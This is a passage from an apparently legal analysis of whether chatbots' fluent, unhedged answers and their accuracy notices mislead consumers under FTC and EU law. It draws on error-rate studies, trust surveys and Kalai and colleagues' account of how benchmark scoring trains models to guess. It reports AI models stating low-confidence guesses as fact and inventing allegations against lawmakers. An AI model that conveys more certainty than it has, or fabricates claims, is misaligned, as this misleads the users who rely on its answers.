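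Walters had made a version of this argument, saying that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason considered this only as possible evidence of malice and rejected it. The argument would be central in a consumer case, because people use a research tool to find facts, and a warning that it may invent them casts doubt on the main thing they were offered.

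A company can avoid the conflict by promising less. If it advertises a chatbot that helps patients prepare questions for their doctor, a notice that the answers may be wrong fits the product, because the patient will soon see a doctor who can correct them. If it advertises the chatbot as "a doctor in your pocket," customers who heed the same notice have to disregard the reason the company gave them for using it.

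## Experiments on what users infer from fluent answers and from warnings

Whether a warning corrects a false impression depends on what people believed before and after reading it. Judges and regulators have mostly had to guess at these beliefs. Italy's AGCM assumed that people would trust DeepSeek fully without a clear warning, and the German judges in the clinic case assumed that many people trust computers more than humans. Researchers have measured some of these beliefs, though not to test a legal claim. To use this research, a lawyer would need to know both how often chatbots are wrong and how often people think they are wrong.

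### How often chatbots are wrong

In October 2026, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on questions that American voters ask, using wording copied from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The nonprofit's founder reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) that 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained inaccurate or outdated information. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made a voter miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The 5.9% figure may be more useful in court because those errors are the most likely to affect what voters do.

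The average combines widely different results. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic objected that the researchers had run part of the test through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. The nonprofit said it had compared those answers with ones from the website and found them similar. A court would probably want the whole test repeated on the website, since that is what consumers use.

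Many people could be affected. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots. About 42% of those users said they did so to search for information.

Other tests in 2026 produced quite different numbers. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a study of voting answers that counted incomplete answers as well as outdated ones. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) covers a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on a wide range of news topics. For an earlier study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade 2,709 answers to questions about the news.

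| Source | Subject | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner, October 2026 | All election questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner, October 2026 | How to vote | An inaccurate or outdated fact | 13.9% |
| Nix, September 2026 | Voting | Incomplete or outdated information | Nearly a third |
| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
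| Bloomberg Government, May 2026 | Elections | A failure of accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | News | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | News | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |

A company and a regulator could each cite figures from the table that support their position. The Pieces case raised the same difficulty, because the error rate there depended on what the company chose to count. For an implied claim that answers are correct, the relevant rows are those about factual errors, since an answer can have a poor source or lack context and still be true.

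The EBU blurred this distinction when it announced the results as *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (EBU, 2025) and gave the rate as 45%. The most common fault was sourcing, which was seriously deficient in 31% of answers. Some of those answers had no link. The researchers had also told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do, so the sourcing figure may be a poor guide to everyday use.

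The accuracy figure is sounder but old. The researchers collected the answers in May and June 2025 from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in its earlier study to 37%.

Error rates also vary with the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war. A company's claim about its chatbot's accuracy could therefore be true for settled facts while users get much worse results on the news. Any lawsuit would have to specify the kind of question and the product version. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue specified both in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026), naming the six default consumer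 models it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asking each the same types of question about ten states in both English and Spanish.

A chatbot that does well when tested alone may do badly when ordinary people use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. The language models, working alone from the full descriptions, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their usual methods. The models were from 2024, but the result is a reason not to treat a medical exam score as proof that patients get reliable help.

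### What people say they believe

Surveys suggest that many people expect AI answers to be accurate. *Trusted News* (BBC and Ipsos) surveyed 2,000 British adults in May 2025. Just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, as did almost half of those under 35.

"Completely" is a strong word, and a third is well above the share of misled consumers that American courts have accepted. But the BBC asked about AI in general. A lawyer suing OpenAI would have to show what people believed about ChatGPT, and that the belief came from OpenAI's product or advertising rather than, say, a newspaper article or a friend's enthusiasm.

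OnePoll's *Trust, Truth and the Algorithm*, another British survey, reports that 71% of 5,020 adults were confident in AI-generated answers, yet 82% said they double-checked them. Perhaps they check only occasionally, or say they do because it sounds responsible. A company could cite the 82% to show that its warnings work, though a regulator could use the 71% to argue the opposite.

The journalists in the EBU study were more definite about why people trust chatbots: they blamed the confident tone, the tidy structure and the long lists of sources. The Georgian broadcaster's team wrote of a "dangerous illusion of reliability". In one of their examples, a question asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Gemini answered that this had not happened and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the space station instead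 of the planned eight days.

A user who knew nothing about the astronauts might well have believed Gemini. But the journalists were describing how they expected other people to react, and the FTC gives little weight to expert opinion of this kind unless research supports it.

### An experiment on fluent explanations

The most useful research on this point, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. Its participants were 301 American adults recruited online. Each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

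The researchers also recorded the probability each model assigned to its own answer. Users do not normally see this number, but it was a fairly good guide to whether the answer was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right one the higher rating only 59% or 60% of the time. Guessing would have achieved 50%.

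On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated how often the models were right. This is close to the false belief a regulator would want to prove, but the questions were unusually hard for the models. The researchers had deliberately included many on which a model was unsure, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. An expectation of 85% accuracy, though far too high for this experiment, might be about right in daily use.

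The result on length is less affected by this problem. In a second experiment, different participants saw a long explanation, a short one or none for the same answers. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted the answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling which answers were right.

This is probably the most important research finding so far for the law of implied claims. A company decides how long its chatbot's answers usually are, and in this study length alone changed what people believed. The glass of milk in Kraft's commercial had a similar effect, changing what viewers believed about the cheese without adding a false statement. But Steyvers and colleagues asked people about individual answers, not whether they took a long answer as the company's assurance that its chatbot was reliable.

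The models are also several generations old. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, so trusting them is more often justified. That doesn't tell us whether people have become any better at spotting the remaining mistakes, which may even be harder to spot if they are subtler.

### Hedged answers

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the models sounded, using explanations that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For all three models, participants were less confident in the answers at each increase in expressed doubt.

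The researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase happened to match the model's calculated confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not give more correct answers of their own, though, because most of them lacked the specialist knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one and could not look it up, as they could have at home.

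In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues asked 404 participants medical questions and showed most of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but…", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

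If small differences in wording matter this much, a court should be slow to assume that a warning works just because it is honest. "AI-generated, for reference only" and "I'm not sure" are both warnings, but only the second expresses doubt about the particular answer. A company that wants to rely on a warning could first test its exact wording on a few hundred people.

### Fixed notices

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) tested three ways of discouraging people from trusting a model too much, including a standing disclaimer like the ones in ChatGPT and Claude. The 400 participants tried logic questions from a law school entrance exam or estimated quantities from pictures. They answered alone, then saw the model's advice and answered again. The measures made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally did not make them better at deciding when to follow the model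 and when to ignore it.

A general warning would probably have this effect. Suppose a chatbot is right 86 times out of 100, and a notice makes its users slightly more doubtful of every answer. They will reject some of the 14 wrong answers, but also some of the 86 right ones. The notice may still have worked legally, since its readers no longer think the chatbot is always right, but it helps them much less than knowing which answers to check would.

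These experiments also lasted only a single session, and participants were paid for their attention. Someone who has seen the same faint notice under a thousand answers may have stopped reading it. A company would therefore be unwise to rely on a laboratory result alone to prove that its notice corrects long-standing customers' beliefs.

### The decline of medical disclaimers and refusals

Chatbots used to include more warnings in the answers themselves. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, including mammograms and chest X-rays. It counted statements that the AI was not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in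 2025 for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% for the images.

Companies have some good reasons for showing fewer medical disclaimers. The models have improved, and people who see a disclaimer on every answer about a blister learn to skip disclaimers. But the change weakens the defence that chatbots' limits are common knowledge. People who began using chatbots in 2022 were often told, alongside the advice, that the chatbot was not a doctor, while those who started in 2025 hardly ever were. These newer users might reasonably suppose that the chatbot had become qualified, or at least that the company no longer thought the warning was necessary.

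Chatbots also refuse fewer questions about the news than they used to. In the study by the EBU and BBC, they declined 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's earlier study. The two organisations also cite NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, which found that chatbots did not answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 but answered all of them a year later. When a chatbot refuses a question, users can see that it has limits. If it answers everything, they may conclude that it would refuse any question it couldn't answer, though it may just be guessing more often.

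The decline is not universal. In the 2026 voting test, 32% of the Spanish questions produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Spanish speakers therefore got less help, though they also saw more signs that the product could fail.

### Where the 91% figure comes from

The FTC supported its 2026 proposal with the claim that people accept AI outputs "without conducting any further fact checking over 90% of the time", as quoted in Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. According to Sayyed, the FTC's source was a March 2026 Forbes article whose headline attributed to Anthropic the finding that 91% of users do not fact-check AI.

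Anthropic had not measured that. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai from one week in January 2026. It used one of its own models to look for signs of 11 good habits, such as stating a goal clearly or questioning the AI's reasoning. It found signs of users checking important facts and claims in 8.7% of the conversations. The 91% in the headline is presumably the other 91.3%, rounded.

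Anthropic counted conversations, but Forbes wrote about users. If every user had eleven conversations and checked a fact in only one of them, about 91% of conversations would contain no check, even though every user had checked a fact.

The FTC's wording, "over 90% of the time", avoids that mistake, but the FTC makes a bigger one by saying that people accepted the answers without "any further" checking. The study cannot show this, because Anthropic could see only what people typed to Claude. If a user looked up an answer in another tab, the conversation would not show it. Anthropic lists this among the study's limitations and adds that people may also compare an answer with what they already know.

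Many of the conversations may also have contained nothing to check, as when someone asks for a birthday poem or a friendlier version of an email. The 8.7% is a share of all conversations in the sample, and Anthropic does not give a separate rate for those in which the user asked a factual question.

The true rate of checking could still be low. Anthropic left out greetings, test messages and single exchanges, and it thinks its sample leans towards early adopters who are comfortable with AI. Less experienced people who ask one question and leave may check even less. Signs of fact-checking appeared in 5.5% of conversations where Claude produced something like a document or an app, compared with 9.2% of other conversations. Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question polished work because it looks finished, which would support the theory that a fluent product implies its own reliability.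 But it also suggests that people may have tested the apps elsewhere.

The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026), a law firm blog, repeated the stronger form of the figure in a summary of the proposal for companies, again without mentioning that Anthropic could see only the chats. If the FTC used the number in court, the defendant's lawyers could discredit it using only Anthropic's own list of limitations.

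### What this evidence would prove in court

Even a perfect measurement of fact-checking would show only reliance, which was Sayyed's objection to the FTC's use of the figure. To prove an implied claim, a regulator has to show what people thought the company was telling them. The BBC and OnePoll came closer by surveying people about trust, but they did not ask where that trust came from.

The experiments are better for identifying causes. Steyvers and colleagues changed one feature of an answer at a time, so they could be confident that length and hedging affected belief. But the situation was artificial. Participants had not chosen the questions, nothing depended on the answers, and in the trivia test they were told not to look anything up. A worried parent asking about a child's fever would probably read more carefully, but might also be more eager to believe a reassuring answer.

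Mistral told AGCM that everyone knows AI can make mistakes. Every participant in the experiment must have known this, because the task was to estimate how likely the models were to be wrong. They still did little better than chance at picking out the wrong answers. General awareness that AI can make mistakes evidently does not protect people from particular errors.

That does not prove deception, however. A voter may know that a chatbot gets 14% of voting questions wrong but be unable to tell which answers are wrong. She has no false belief about the chatbot. She lacks useful information, and the FTC would normally treat the company's failure to provide it as a pure omission. A second voter, who thinks the error rate is 1%, does have a false belief, and if the company caused it, the company deceived him. Much of the research on overreliance does not distinguish between these two voters, because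 both may act on the same wrong answer.

I think the evidence is strong enough to justify an investigation and to rebut a company that says nobody is misled. The FTC could not win a case that depended on an implied claim of reliability with this evidence alone, unless the claim was already clear from the advertising. A European judge could use the evidence more freely, as background when assessing the average consumer, because EU law does not require a survey.

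### A survey that would test the claim directly

A regulator could fill most of the gap with one well-designed survey. It would first choose a product and a type of question, such as ChatGPT and questions about voting rules, and measure how often the current version answers correctly. Without that figure, the regulator couldn't tell whether consumers' beliefs about the product's accuracy were false.

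The participants should be people who use or might use chatbots for such questions. They would see the real chat screen, including the standing notice, and ask a few questions of their own. The researchers should not tell them the study is about accuracy, because that would make them unusually suspicious.

The survey also needs comparison groups. In the case about biodegradable plastic, the FTC's expert could show some people a bottle with the label and others a bottle without it. Nobody can remove a chatbot's manner so neatly, but the researchers could present the same facts in different ways:

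- the chatbot's normal answer;
- only the bare fact, such as the date of a deadline, with no explanation;
- the normal answer with the measured error rate displayed beside it;
- the normal answer, after the participant has watched the company's advertisements.

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the fluent explanation. A version full of hedges would be a poorer comparison, because the company could object that the hedges conveyed doubt. The third group would show whether better disclosure changes what participants believe, and the fourth would separate the effect of the advertising from that of the product.

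The first question should be open, for example "What, if anything, does this product tell you about its answers?" Some people will mention accuracy without prompting, and their responses are the most persuasive. The researchers would then ask directly whether the company suggests anything about how many answers are right, with "no" and "don't know" among the options. Those who say yes would then say how many out of 100 it suggests are right. Thompson Medical's survey failed because it had no direct question about the disputed claim, but a leading question would be just as easy to attack.

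Suppose the chatbot is right 86 times out of 100. Of 400 people who saw the normal answers, 45% say the company is suggesting that at least 95 are right. Of another 400 who saw only the bare facts, 25% say so. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Even the low end, about 13.5 points, would be comparable to the 10% or 15% of misled buyers that an appeals court has let the FTC rely on.

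If both groups were at 45%, the fluent explanations would have added nothing, because people would already have held their belief. The regulator might then argue instead that offering the product at all implies a minimum level of accuracy, as the FTC reasoned about a hypothetical car that could not go faster than 35 miles per hour.

To test materiality, the researchers would also tell participants the true error rate and ask what they would do differently. For the FTC, an answer that they would stop using the chatbot to look up deadlines would be enough. A European authority would want to know whether they would choose another product or cancel a subscription. Kraft's two surveys got very different results from questions about importance and questions about changed behaviour, so the researchers should ask both kinds of question.

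Ideally, they would repeat the survey after participants had used the chatbot for a few weeks. Some would have caught it in a mistake and lowered their estimates. Others would have received plausible answers, never checked any of them, and become more confident.

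## Whether an answer with no advertising behind it can be a claim

A survey could show what users believe about a chatbot, but a court would still have to decide whether the company had told them anything. That question is hardest when there is no advertising. Suppose a freelance designer in Denver, who has never seen an advertisement for a chatbot, opens a free one in early June and asks when her second estimated tax payment is due. The correct date is June 15, but the chatbot answers July 15 and explains that the payment is due after the quarter ends. She pays a month late and owes a small penalty.

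### The wrong date under the US test

The FTC would first need a representation, omission or practice that was likely to mislead the consumer. The false statement about July 15 is about tax, so to show deception about the chatbot, the FTC would probably have to find a further message about the chatbot itself.

A regulator could argue that a plainly stated date implies that the company has grounds for it. The FTC already applies this reasoning to advertisers' objective claims, though it did not extend it to chatbot answers in its cases against DoNotPay and Workado. A regulator could also argue that a company offering to answer tax questions implies that its product is reasonably fit to answer them, as a car maker implies that its cars can reach normal speeds. But one wrong date is weak evidence of unfitness, because even a chatbot that gets 999 out of 1,000 tax deadlines right will mislead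 somebody.

The designer reasonably understood the answer "July 15" to mean that date. It is less clear that a reasonable user would also take the answer as a message about how often the chatbot is right. No slogan or demonstration makes that message obvious, so the FTC would want a survey of users.

Materiality would be the easiest element to prove. Accuracy is central to how well a chatbot works, and the designer acted on what she read. The FTC would still probably lose, because it could not show that the company had made a claim about its product. An unfairness case would not need such a claim, but the designer could have avoided the harm by taking a minute to check the date on the tax authority's website. The FTC would have to argue that she had no reason to suspect a problem, much as it argued for the farmers who did not know why they should not open the fuel cap.

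### The wrong date under the EU test

If she lives in Milan and asks about an Italian deadline, the answer could be a commercial practice, because the directive covers a trader's conduct while supplying a product as well as before the sale. One answer to one person may be enough. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that the Hungarian cable company UPC could have engaged in a misleading practice by giving a single customer wrong information about the period a bill covered, although UPC was describing its own service.

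Article 6 lists the subjects that a misleading action must concern, and tax deadlines are not among them. The authority would instead have to rely on the results to be expected from using the chatbot, which again requires an implied claim of reliability. It would also have to connect the answer to a choice about the product, and paying tax late is not such a choice. The answer cannot have influenced the user's decision to open the chatbot, because she had not yet seen it, so at most it persuaded her to keep using it.

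Article 7, on misleading omissions, is more promising. If the company gave no warning, AGCM's theory about DeepSeek would apply almost unchanged, because she chose the chatbot without learning that it might invent an answer. On that theory, the violation is the failure to warn her, which happened before she typed anything, so AGCM could bring the same case even if the chatbot had given her the right date.

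### Adding a notice, test results and a low probability

Suppose the company had put a small notice under the chat box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes and that users should check important information. In Italy this would probably end the omission case, since AGCM accepted similar notices from three companies. In the United States the FTC could still allege an implied claim that mistakes about deadlines are rare. But few things a user could ask about are easier to check than a deadline, and the notice told her to check.

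The notice looks worse if the company's own tests show that the chatbot gets 30% of tax deadlines wrong, against 3% of factual questions in general. The company would then be warning that errors are possible when it knows they are frequent on one subject. The company's knowledge alone does not create an implied claim that users never perceived. However, the test results would show that any implied claim of reliability on tax was false, and the FTC could call the notice a half-truth. A European authority could argue that the company had withheld material information, and that a diligent company would have disclosed the problem or stopped the chatbot from answering these questions.

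Finally, suppose the model had calculated a probability of only 30% for July 15 and 25% for June 15, with the rest spread over other dates, but the designer saw an answer that expressed no doubt. An accountant who thought a date was 30% likely to be right, and gave it to a client without saying she was unsure, would be misleading the client even if she had never boasted about her skill. Of the three changes, this one comes closest to deception by the answer alone, because the wording conveyed more certainty than the system had calculated.

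US deception law does not require intent, so it would be a weak defense for the company to say that no employee knew about the 30%. The company could better reply that the 30% measures how likely the model was to produce certain words, which is an imperfect guide to whether those words are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training and less well after later training.

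### The case for treating the manner as a claim

Section 5 bans deceptive practices as well as deceptive words, and Colgate-Palmolive lost over what viewers saw on the screen. Delivering every answer in the same assured manner is also a practice. A publisher of hiking maps might survey some paths, guess others and print them all as solid lines. Even if no path is labelled as surveyed, hikers will take a solid line to mean that somebody checked. The publisher knows which lines are guesses and could have used dashes for them. A chatbot company is in much the same position if it can measure which answers are less reliable but presents them all alike.

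The company also helps make the chatbot's answers sound assured. Developers train models partly on ratings from people who compare answers. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) cites evidence that these raters find assertive answers more believable, so training on their ratings can reward assurance whether or not the model has any basis for it. Companies also decide what their chatbots refuse, so users may take any answer as a sign that the question was suitable.

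### "Careless speech"

Wachter and her colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute call this kind of output "careless speech" and define it by its form and content. The output must be a response to a factual question that users receive as authoritative or correct. It meets this test if an average user would reasonably take the text to be true because of how it reads, even if the company never described it that way. A factual statement with no sign of doubt normally qualifies. The response must also have at least one defect from a list that includes invented facts, missing context, one-sided sources, missing or misused references, and no signal of uncertainty.

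The designer's answer meets both parts of the definition of careless speech. The part about form closely resembles the test for an implied claim, since it depends on what an average user reasonably takes from the text and requires no advertising. But careless speech covers much that a consumer regulator could not pursue. A summary of ethics drawn entirely from Western philosophers might count as careless speech without misleading anyone about the product. Wachter and colleagues worry most about small errors that only an expert would notice, which they expect to degrade shared knowledge over many years. A regulator would find it very hard to trace that harm to a customer's decision.

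The court ruling they find most promising concerned Google's autocomplete function, which suggests the rest of a search as the user types. The chairman of a food supplement company sued because Google added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. He lost in two lower courts, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled for him in 2013. The suggestions reflected what other people had typed, and Google did not present them as facts. But the judges accepted that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name, because Google designed the function to be helpful. They inferred this expectation from how the product works, without relying on any advertising.

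However, the ruling protects personal reputation, and it required Google to act only after learning of a violation. By analogy, a chatbot company might be responsible for the wrong tax date only if somebody had already reported it.

Wachter and colleagues doubted that consumer law was enough. They considered consumer protection perhaps the closest fit among the public interests that EU courts recognise, but found it unclear whether existing law covered careless speech. (They discussed the directive on unfair practices only briefly, as a law about advertising, and wrote before AGCM had applied it to chatbots.) They therefore proposed a new legal duty for developers to align their models with the truth, draw on a variety of sources, involve the public in contentious choices and report on how they did all this. The University of Oxford's (2024) summary of the proposal adds openness about a model's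 limitations, built-in fact checking and confidence scores. Under such a duty, a court would not need to decide what an answer had implied about the chatbot, because the company would owe users a duty of care over the answer itself.

### The case for treating the answer as only a product

The answer is the product the designer came for, and a defect in a product is not automatically a false claim about it. A cake that collapses on the way home does not prove that the baker lied about her skill. If every failure broke an implied promise of competence, deception law would cover much of what the law on negligence and faulty goods covers now, without requiring proof of carelessness or loss. ICLE argues more narrowly that disagreeing with one chatbot response would not ordinarily establish a violation of Section 5.

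This argument is persuasive about a single wrong date, but less so if the company knows that a whole category of answers is bad. A baker misleads her customers without saying anything if she knows that a third of her cakes will collapse and displays them among the sound ones.

The company can also argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes. That defence is weak when the question is about a tax deadline, because the government publishes the date and the question seems easy. Somebody who would double-check a chatbot's legal argument might not think to check the date.

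In the United States, the company could also argue that its chatbot's answers are protected speech. ICLE calls them an expressive product and compares them to search results. A federal court in Oklahoma treated Google's rankings as opinions in *Search King v. Google* (2003), and a New York court protected a Chinese search engine accused of censoring pro-democracy material in *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014). ICLE also cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who falsely claimed to have received the Medal of Honor, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat falsehood as a general exception to the First Amendment. ICLE therefore expects the FTC to lose an unfairness case over wrong answers, because the agency would be treating speech itself as the injury.

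These precedents fit the designer's case badly. A search ranking expresses an opinion about which pages matter, whereas the due date of a tax payment is a fact. Alvarez was not providing a service to his audience. Sayyed also notes that fraud still lacks full protection, citing the Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Chiles v. Salazar*. He reads the same decision as applying rigorous scrutiny to viewpoint-based rules on what licensed professionals tell clients in private, so advice does not lose protection just because it is personal. The Court has not decided how any of this applies to chatbots. In the case about social media companies' choices, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked "what about AI, which is rapidly evolving?" and left the question open.

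A regulator could reduce the constitutional risk by challenging only the company's implied message about its product, which would be commercial speech, and using error rates to show that the message was false. Florida can try this with OpenAI because it can cite the company's advertisements. In the designer's case, the message would have to come from the answers, and a court that regarded the answers as protected expression might be reluctant to interpret them as making a sales claim.

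### Why models guess

The FTC's proposed footnote excuses hallucinations that come from technical and resource limits rather than design decisions, so the designer's case could depend on why the chatbot guessed. Kalai and three co-authors, two of them his colleagues at OpenAI, trace guessing to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate an enormous body of text. It can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with some small corrections, a model's error rate when writing statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones. It follows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model will probably be wrong about at least about 20% of birthdays, even if every sentence it learned from was true. These errors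 are a technical limit of a model at that stage.

A finished chatbot can avoid passing on errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had only a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Few people would use such a program, so the developer of a real chatbot has to decide how much it should attempt.

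In the second stage, developers refine the model and measure it on benchmarks. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit at best, and might rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing invented facts. Developers who train for high scores therefore train models to guess. Web search does not remove this incentive, because guessing can still raise the score whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

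In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek's chatbot for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Making a wrong answer cost more than silence

Kalai and colleagues would tell the model how confident it must be before answering, and mark it accordingly. Call the required confidence t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is

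p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only above the required confidence. The penalty for an error is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 0.75/0.25 = 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for the 75% threshold, which does not fit its formula.)

Under the 75% rule, the model that gave July 15 a 30% chance would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, by answering and 0 by declining. Under ordinary grading it would average 0.3 points by answering, so ordinary grading rewards the reply the designer received. A model that was 80% sure would average 0.2 points by answering under the 75% rule, so it should answer.

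The proposal is for benchmarks, where the researchers think it impractical to match penalties to the real harm an error would do. A company that sells a product for known uses could match them more closely by setting a high confidence threshold for tax questions and a low one for film trivia. If its chatbot states as fact an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the effective threshold is below 30%, whether or not anyone at the company chose it.

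### How often models decline to answer

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below apply the penalties just described to OpenAI's percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
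| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost nothing | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Points per 100 questions, errors cost 3 | −56 | −201 |

The older o4-mini scores higher under ordinary grading, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as the newer model. Per 100 questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. It would be hard to call those 49 errors unavoidable, but the models differ in other ways, so the improvement may not come entirely from declining more often. The newer model was also wrong in 26 of the 48 cases where it did answer. It was still poor at detecting when its answers would be wrong, and that part of the problem does look technical.

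More recent models do better on a harder test that deducts points for wrong answers, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. In November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they were right barely more often than wrong (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On the firm's later leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

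Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, 68%. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had no more right answers than Fable 5.1, so by the same formula it answered at most about 14% wrongly and declined at least 18%. Leading companies evidently still make different choices about when a model should guess.

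The term "hallucination rate" can mislead a lawyer because it may differ from the error rate. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines it as the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining to answer, among those it does not answer correctly. By that definition, o4-mini's hallucination rate on SimpleQA would be 99%, whereas OpenAI gives its error rate as 75%.

### If hallucinations become avoidable

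OpenAI says that accuracy will never reach 100%, but in the same post it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". The two statements are consistent, since a model can lack an answer and say so. The second is more useful to anyone suing the company. OpenAI also says that under its Model Spec, its published guidelines for model behavior, admitting uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. The designer never read the guidelines, so OpenAI made no claim to her through them, but they would still help to show what the company considered good practice.

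The Massachusetts Attorney General and twenty other attorneys general warned the FTC that hallucinations may eventually become "abatable outputs stemming from developers' design choices", meaning errors that developers could reduce if they chose to. OpenAI's figures suggest this was already partly true in 2025.

The FTC's distinction between technical limits and unexpected aims might then count against the companies. A developer who rewards a model for guessing because benchmarks do so is pursuing a high score, and few users would expect to be given an answer with a 30% chance of being right for that reason. The developer could answer that people prefer a likely answer to no answer. That may well be true for film titles, but a company that believed it was also true for tax deadlines could have asked its users.

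The designer's lawyers would want to know whether the company already had a version of the model that would have declined her question or looked up the date. If the company reserved that version for paying customers, it could still argue that its resources were limited.

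## New York's vetoed bill to require accuracy warnings

Legislators can avoid the dispute over what a chatbot's answers imply by requiring its maker to warn users. New York's legislature tried this with Assembly Bill 3411-B, which would have required companies to tell users that generative AI outputs may be inaccurate. The bill passed almost unanimously in March 2026, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in November, partly because she thought it might violate the First Amendment.

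### From false allegations to a bill

In April 2024 a tipster sent City & State, a news outlet that covers New York politics, a screenshot from Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. Someone had typed a state lawmaker's name and "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024) reports that the outlet then tried more than a dozen lawmakers' names. For most of them, Meta AI invented allegations, investigations and punishments. One story involved a state senator who did not exist. When asked directly whether a lawmaker had been accused, the chatbot often answered correctly that it had found nothing.

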